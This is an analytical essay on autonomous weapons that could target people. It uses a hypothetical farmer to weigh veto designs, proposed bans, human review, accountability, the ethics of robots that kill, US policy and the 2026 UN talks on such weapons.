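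The people with the easiest access to a robot are on its own side. Malinki could not change his officers' moral beliefs that afternoon, but a commander with the right password could set a robot to treat everyone outdoors after five o'clock as hostile. A government could get a robot to fire at a suspected drug boat by classifying the crew as enemy fighters, without changing its rule against attacking civilians.

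Armies could require two people to approve any change and keep a copy of every version with an independent lawyer. These measures would help against a rogue major, and the records could help convict him. They would help less against a government that can replace the lawyer, as Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force.

Identical software creates another weakness. If each of 30 soldiers independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing a criminal order, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 per cent. Soldiers influence one another, so the figure would probably be lower, and one refusal may not stop the others, as My Lai showed. But 30 robots with the same program would all refuse or all comply, so anyone who altered the program to make them comply would remove every possible objector.

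### A veto that can only withhold force

A more modest design would give the robot a veto and no power to start an attack. A person chooses the target and orders the shot, and the robot's weapon fires only if its software raises no objection:

*fire* = *human order* ∧ ¬*veto*.

If people give the same orders with or without the veto, it can only prevent attacks, so a faulty or hacked veto can stop a lawful shot but cannot choose a new victim. The law hardly ever obliges soldiers to attack, so wrongly withholding a shot is rarely illegal, though it may be disastrous for the people the shot would have protected. The design also meets much of Shany and Shereshevsky's concern, because a person can still decide to spare the target.

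The main risk of the veto is that people will become careless. Suppose a commander would wrongly order the robot to shoot 5 of every 100 protected people it meets, and the veto stops 60 per cent of those shots. Two people would die instead of five. If he came to rely on the veto, stopped checking and gave 15 wrong orders, six would die. With these numbers, the veto saves lives only while he gives fewer than 12.5 wrong orders per 100 people. It would also do little good if the same lying neighbour had convinced both the commander and the software that the farmer was a fighter.

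Somebody must also decide whether anyone can override the veto. If nobody can, an enemy who learns to trigger it can disable the weapon. If the commander can override it alone, the veto is only a warning, although it would still make it harder for him to claim later that he did not know. A second officer outside his chain of command could decide instead, but probably not in time to help soldiers under fire. They would have to defend themselves with their own weapons.

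Those weapons also let the commander get around the veto. If the robot will not fire at the farmer, the commander can order a soldier to do it, and the soldier then has to decide whether to refuse.

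## Should this decision be left to a machine?

Unlike a robot with a veto, an autonomous weapon selects a person and fires without human approval. The Red Cross and several campaign groups want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Some roboticists and lawyers would permit them if they comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do. Others would limit where the weapons operate and what they target so that they are unlikely to encounter anyone like the farmer, or would have machines advise while a person decides.

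### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) bases the case for a ban largely on the risk of error. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. Those at risk include wounded or surrendering fighters as well as civilians such as the farmer. The ICRC also worries that once armies acquire these weapons, police forces might use them against people whom the law lets police kill only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might buy and modify them.

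The ICRC's proposed text would prohibit any system that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". A target profile is the description against which the weapon compares its sensor data. The proposal's last clause would probably cover even a robot whose manufacturer claims it targets rifles, not people, because a rifle moving across a hillside at shoulder height represents a person.

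Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots want the same ban, but focus more on who makes the decision. *Box V* (2026), the coalition's statement to government experts, welcomes draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line", according to WGCU. People who hold this view would object to the robot even if it recognised farmers perfectly.

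A drawback of the ban is that the robot could not choose to shoot the villager even when he is firing at the patrol and is therefore a lawful target. A soldier could still fire the robot's gun by remote control, unless the enemy had jammed the radio link.

In the Lieber Institute article on target selection, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, disputes part of the ICRC's reasoning. As he describes it, the ICRC holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activating an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target at that point. Verification requires the attacker to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the law permits attacks on that kind of target, and confirm that the particular person or object is of that kind. Before the patrol leaves, its commander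 can decide that enemy fighters are lawful targets, but he cannot confirm that the man on the hillside is a fighter because nobody has seen the man yet.

Sari argues that if a human had to make every legal determination, all autonomous weapons would be unlawful, including the anti-radar weapons that the ICRC would only restrict. When an attack requires a judgement that the weapon's users could not make in advance, he thinks the weapon can return control to a person, make the judgement itself if it is good enough, or break off the attack. Supporters of a ban can accept much of this and still have a good reason to keep the robot from targeting people if nobody can check the farmer's status before activation and the robot cannot do so reliably afterwards.

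### The same standard as soldiers

Ronald Arkin expects robots to eventually behave better than soldiers. He has supported a moratorium until they can match soldiers' conduct, but he opposes a permanent ban because better machines might save civilians.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that the law of armed conflict does not forbid autonomous weapons as such. A weapon is unlawful in itself if there is no setting in which its users can direct it at a lawful target, or none in which they can limit its effects. Otherwise, they thought, lawfulness depends on how a commander uses the weapon. A robot that confuses farmers with fighters may therefore be lawful in an empty desert but not in the village.

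In an essay the same year, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman added that autonomy would arrive in small steps, so there would be no obvious point at which a ban should start. They also expected some states to ignore a ban. They wanted governments to develop common standards as the technology improved and to review each weapon against them.

The comparison with soldiers is hard to apply because an average can hide who bears the risk. Suppose patrols meet 1,000 protected people, 50 of whom carry rifles. Soldiers wrongly kill ten of them, three with rifles and seven without. Robots wrongly kill six, all with rifles. The army could truthfully report 40 per cent fewer wrongful deaths, even though the chance of being killed had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent for armed civilians such as the farmer.

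The number of encounters matters as well. If robots make half as many mistakes per encounter but are so cheap that the army sends out three times as many patrols, wrongful deaths rise by half.

The robots' consistency can protect farmers as well as endanger them. If investigators find out why one robot shot a farmer, engineers may be able to correct all the others overnight, which no army can do with its soldiers. But someone has to investigate the first death, and the army has to admit that the man was a farmer and not a combatant.

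### Weapons only where the farmer is not

The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier UN drafts contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft left it out. The limit would rule out attacks on the propane tanks that the Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia was apparently built to find, since they are not military by nature.

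Some existing weapons come close to this model. Sari describes Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored list, and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a harder task because it is trained to recognize a type of target and searches for it with a camera, but neither weapon has to determine why a man is carrying a rifle.

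The argument from speed is most convincing for targets such as incoming missiles. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop one, and the ship could sink if each shot had to wait for a person's approval. The farmer is guarding his animals and has not aimed at anyone, so the patrol loses little by taking another minute to decide.

Confinement does not remove every risk to people. Herdsmen cross deserts, and the farmer could be standing beside a tank when a missile reaches it. Someone would then have to judge whether the expected harm to him was excessive. Sari notes that this judgment is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Designers could make the weapon call off an attack whenever civilians or their property were at risk, but it would then often be useless near a town. Limits on targets also do little to protect a tank crew climbing out to surrender as the missile arrives.

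### A machine that advises

In the most cautious arrangement, software may find the farmer and estimate whether he is a fighter, but a person decides whether to shoot. The Congressional Research Service calls a weapon semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A "human on the loop" weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator is distracted, that weapon may kill the farmer, while a semi-autonomous one would not fire because the operator had not selected him.

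Human review is useful only if the reviewer can disagree with the machine and sometimes does. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man. They also said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

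The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. If their account is right, the review would not have helped the farmer, because he is a man. One reviewer needs 33 minutes to check 100 people at 20 seconds each, but 33 hours, or more than four working days, at 20 minutes each. An army that wants many targets a day will be tempted by the shorter review unless it employs far more reviewers.

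Better-documented evidence comes from air defence. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the battery's crew had waited.

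Experiments also support this. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and her colleagues reported in 1999, students without an automated aid missed about 3 per cent of certain events. Students with a usually reliable aid missed about 41 per cent of the same events when it failed to alert them. The study did not test soldiers or decisions to kill.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, but a short course could make some operators too trusting.

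An army could test its reviewers by adding known civilians to the target lists used in exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. It would also have to give reviewers evidence that the program had not already filtered, and let them reject targets without harming their careers. According to allAfrica (2026), a machine's nominal supervisor "offers little protection if they cannot understand or influence its actions".

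Human review is more practical for the farmer than for the villager who is already shooting. A soldier can watch the farmer through the robot's camera, ask someone in the village about him, or walk up the hill. The patrol has no time for this when the villager is shooting, but the soldiers under fire can judge for themselves what he is doing.

### Who answers for the farmer's death?

If an autonomous weapon kills the farmer, his family may ask who is to blame. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow considered the programmer, the commander and the machine. The programmer may have warned the army about the robot's limits and been unable to predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commander could not control whom the robot chose to kill. Blaming the robot achieves nothing, since it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow compared such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently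 for adults to control each shot but understand too little to bear full responsibility. He concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

Schmitt and Thurnher would hold the commander responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. A commander who sends a robot into a farming village, knowing that it cannot recognise farmers, is like a gunner who shells a town without looking. Anderson and Waxman object to treating criminal trials of individuals as the main way to enforce the law of war. In their view, enforcement has traditionally depended more on holding states and armies to account.

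The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare the problem to engineering. Societies decide how often a bridge or a medicine may fail, and they blame its makers if it fails more often. If everyone meets a reasonable standard and a robot still kills the farmer, his death may be nobody's fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. The farmer's family would then receive compensation without proving who made the mistake.

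If the manufacturer concealed a high error rate, or the commander sent the robot somewhere it had never been tested, there is someone to blame. Sparrow's responsibility gap remains only when everybody took proper care. A soldier who shoots the farmer after an honest and reasonable mistake is not guilty of a crime either, but he can at least tell the family what he saw and why he fired. A robot's recording might be more accurate than his memory, but it would not be an explanation from the person who made the choice.

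A more practical problem is that engineers, testers, officers and suppliers may each have contributed a little, so each can blame the others. Prosecutors also generally have to prove intent or knowledge for the war crime of attacking civilians, so many careless people escape conviction. Naming one officer who must answer for each deployment would make it harder to shift blame, and compensation of the kind Crootof proposes would help the victim's family whether or not anyone was convicted.

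Governments disagree about whether the law needs to change. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the UN expert group, told Reuters that some want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, because existing law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. Others, including Russia and the United States, consider existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint.

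### Dignity and the licence to kill

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should decide whether to take a life even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. On this view, a machine that kills the farmer for matching a pattern treats him as an object, because nobody has considered him as an individual.

Critics answer that artillery crews and soldiers laying mines rarely consider their victims as individuals either. They also doubt that the farmer would accept a higher risk of death just to have a human make the decision. Defenders can reply that a gunner has decided to attack a particular place at a particular time, while the commander of an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, or when. But the objection also applies to soldiers who shoot people for matching a description, as American personnel did in Uruzgan.

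Some philosophers think the permission to kill in war depends on something only human soldiers have. Paul Kahn, an American legal scholar, argued in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002) that soldiers may kill one another because each side exposes the other to danger. An army that fights without risk undermines this justification. A robot patrol would be an extreme case, although bombing from a great height raises the same problem.

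Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins (2020) base the permission to kill enemy soldiers on a "martial contract". They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only for attacks by other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. In their view, a commander cannot pass this permission to a robot, so he wrongs enemy soldiers if he sends a robot to kill them.

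The objection that a robot has no right to fight is weak as a claim about existing law. Treaties give combatants that right, and a soldier who launches a missile exercises it even though the missile has no rights. Most lawyers would say the same of a robot. The objection is more plausible as a moral claim, but it mainly protects enemy soldiers. The farmer never gave up his right not to be attacked, so neither a soldier nor a robot may attack him. The villager joined no army and accepted no contract, so the soldiers' case for shooting him rests on what he is doing.

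### What American policy requires

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The edition of 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) cites in the longer paper behind his article, does not ban weapons that select people as targets. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN experts, the US government explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control.

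The directive is more specific about testing and limits. The army must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions from review include certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles.

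A robot that chose people to shoot in the village would therefore need those reviews. If it passed them, the directive would not require anyone to look at the farmer before the robot fired. The commander might exercise the required judgement by choosing the village, the hours and the description of a target, without ever seeing the farmer.

### What the UN talks have produced

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group agreed by consensus on "elements" of a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding.

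Before the agreement, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A weapon falls outside the definition when the people carrying out an attack have identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. A robot is therefore excluded if an officer points out three gunmen in a house, but the definition still applies if the officer tells it to find "armed persons", because that does not identify a specific group.

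The wording on human judgement was more disputed. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Australia, Germany, Britain and others supported this phrase in 2025, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Sari reports that the June 2026 draft required a level of judgement and control appropriate to the operational context and the system's characteristics.

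In den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week and said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records him as saying that the report also specifies how people exercise that control. He did not repeat the phrase "context-appropriate", but he said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A day before the agreement, he had explained that he chose this wording because it is difficult to ensure that somebody does understand a weapon, but a text can require that it be understandable. A commander might therefore not understand a robot that meets this requirement.

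Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final text ties human control and judgement to legal compliance. It also lists what negotiators removed, including references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had called the last four essential a few weeks earlier, and Sari had treated them as the test of whether an army may delegate a task to a machine at all. According to Human Rights Watch, negotiators also narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of armed conflict. This could affect the farmer if his rifle is a matter for the police.

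Even the remaining words may not require much. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not mean constant human control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. It did not say whether self-protection includes shooting a farmer who aims at the robot. Austria, by contrast, regretted that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

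In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to ask the parties to the convention to negotiate further rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to allAfrica. A year earlier the General Assembly had asked the parties only to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

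At the convention's Review Conference in November, the parties settled for two more years of expert work instead of treaty negotiations. A News reports that the instrument will cover how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and that the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so one opponent can block it. Before the conference, the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

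Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. It would bind only the states that joined it, so the United States, Russia and Israel could keep their own policies.
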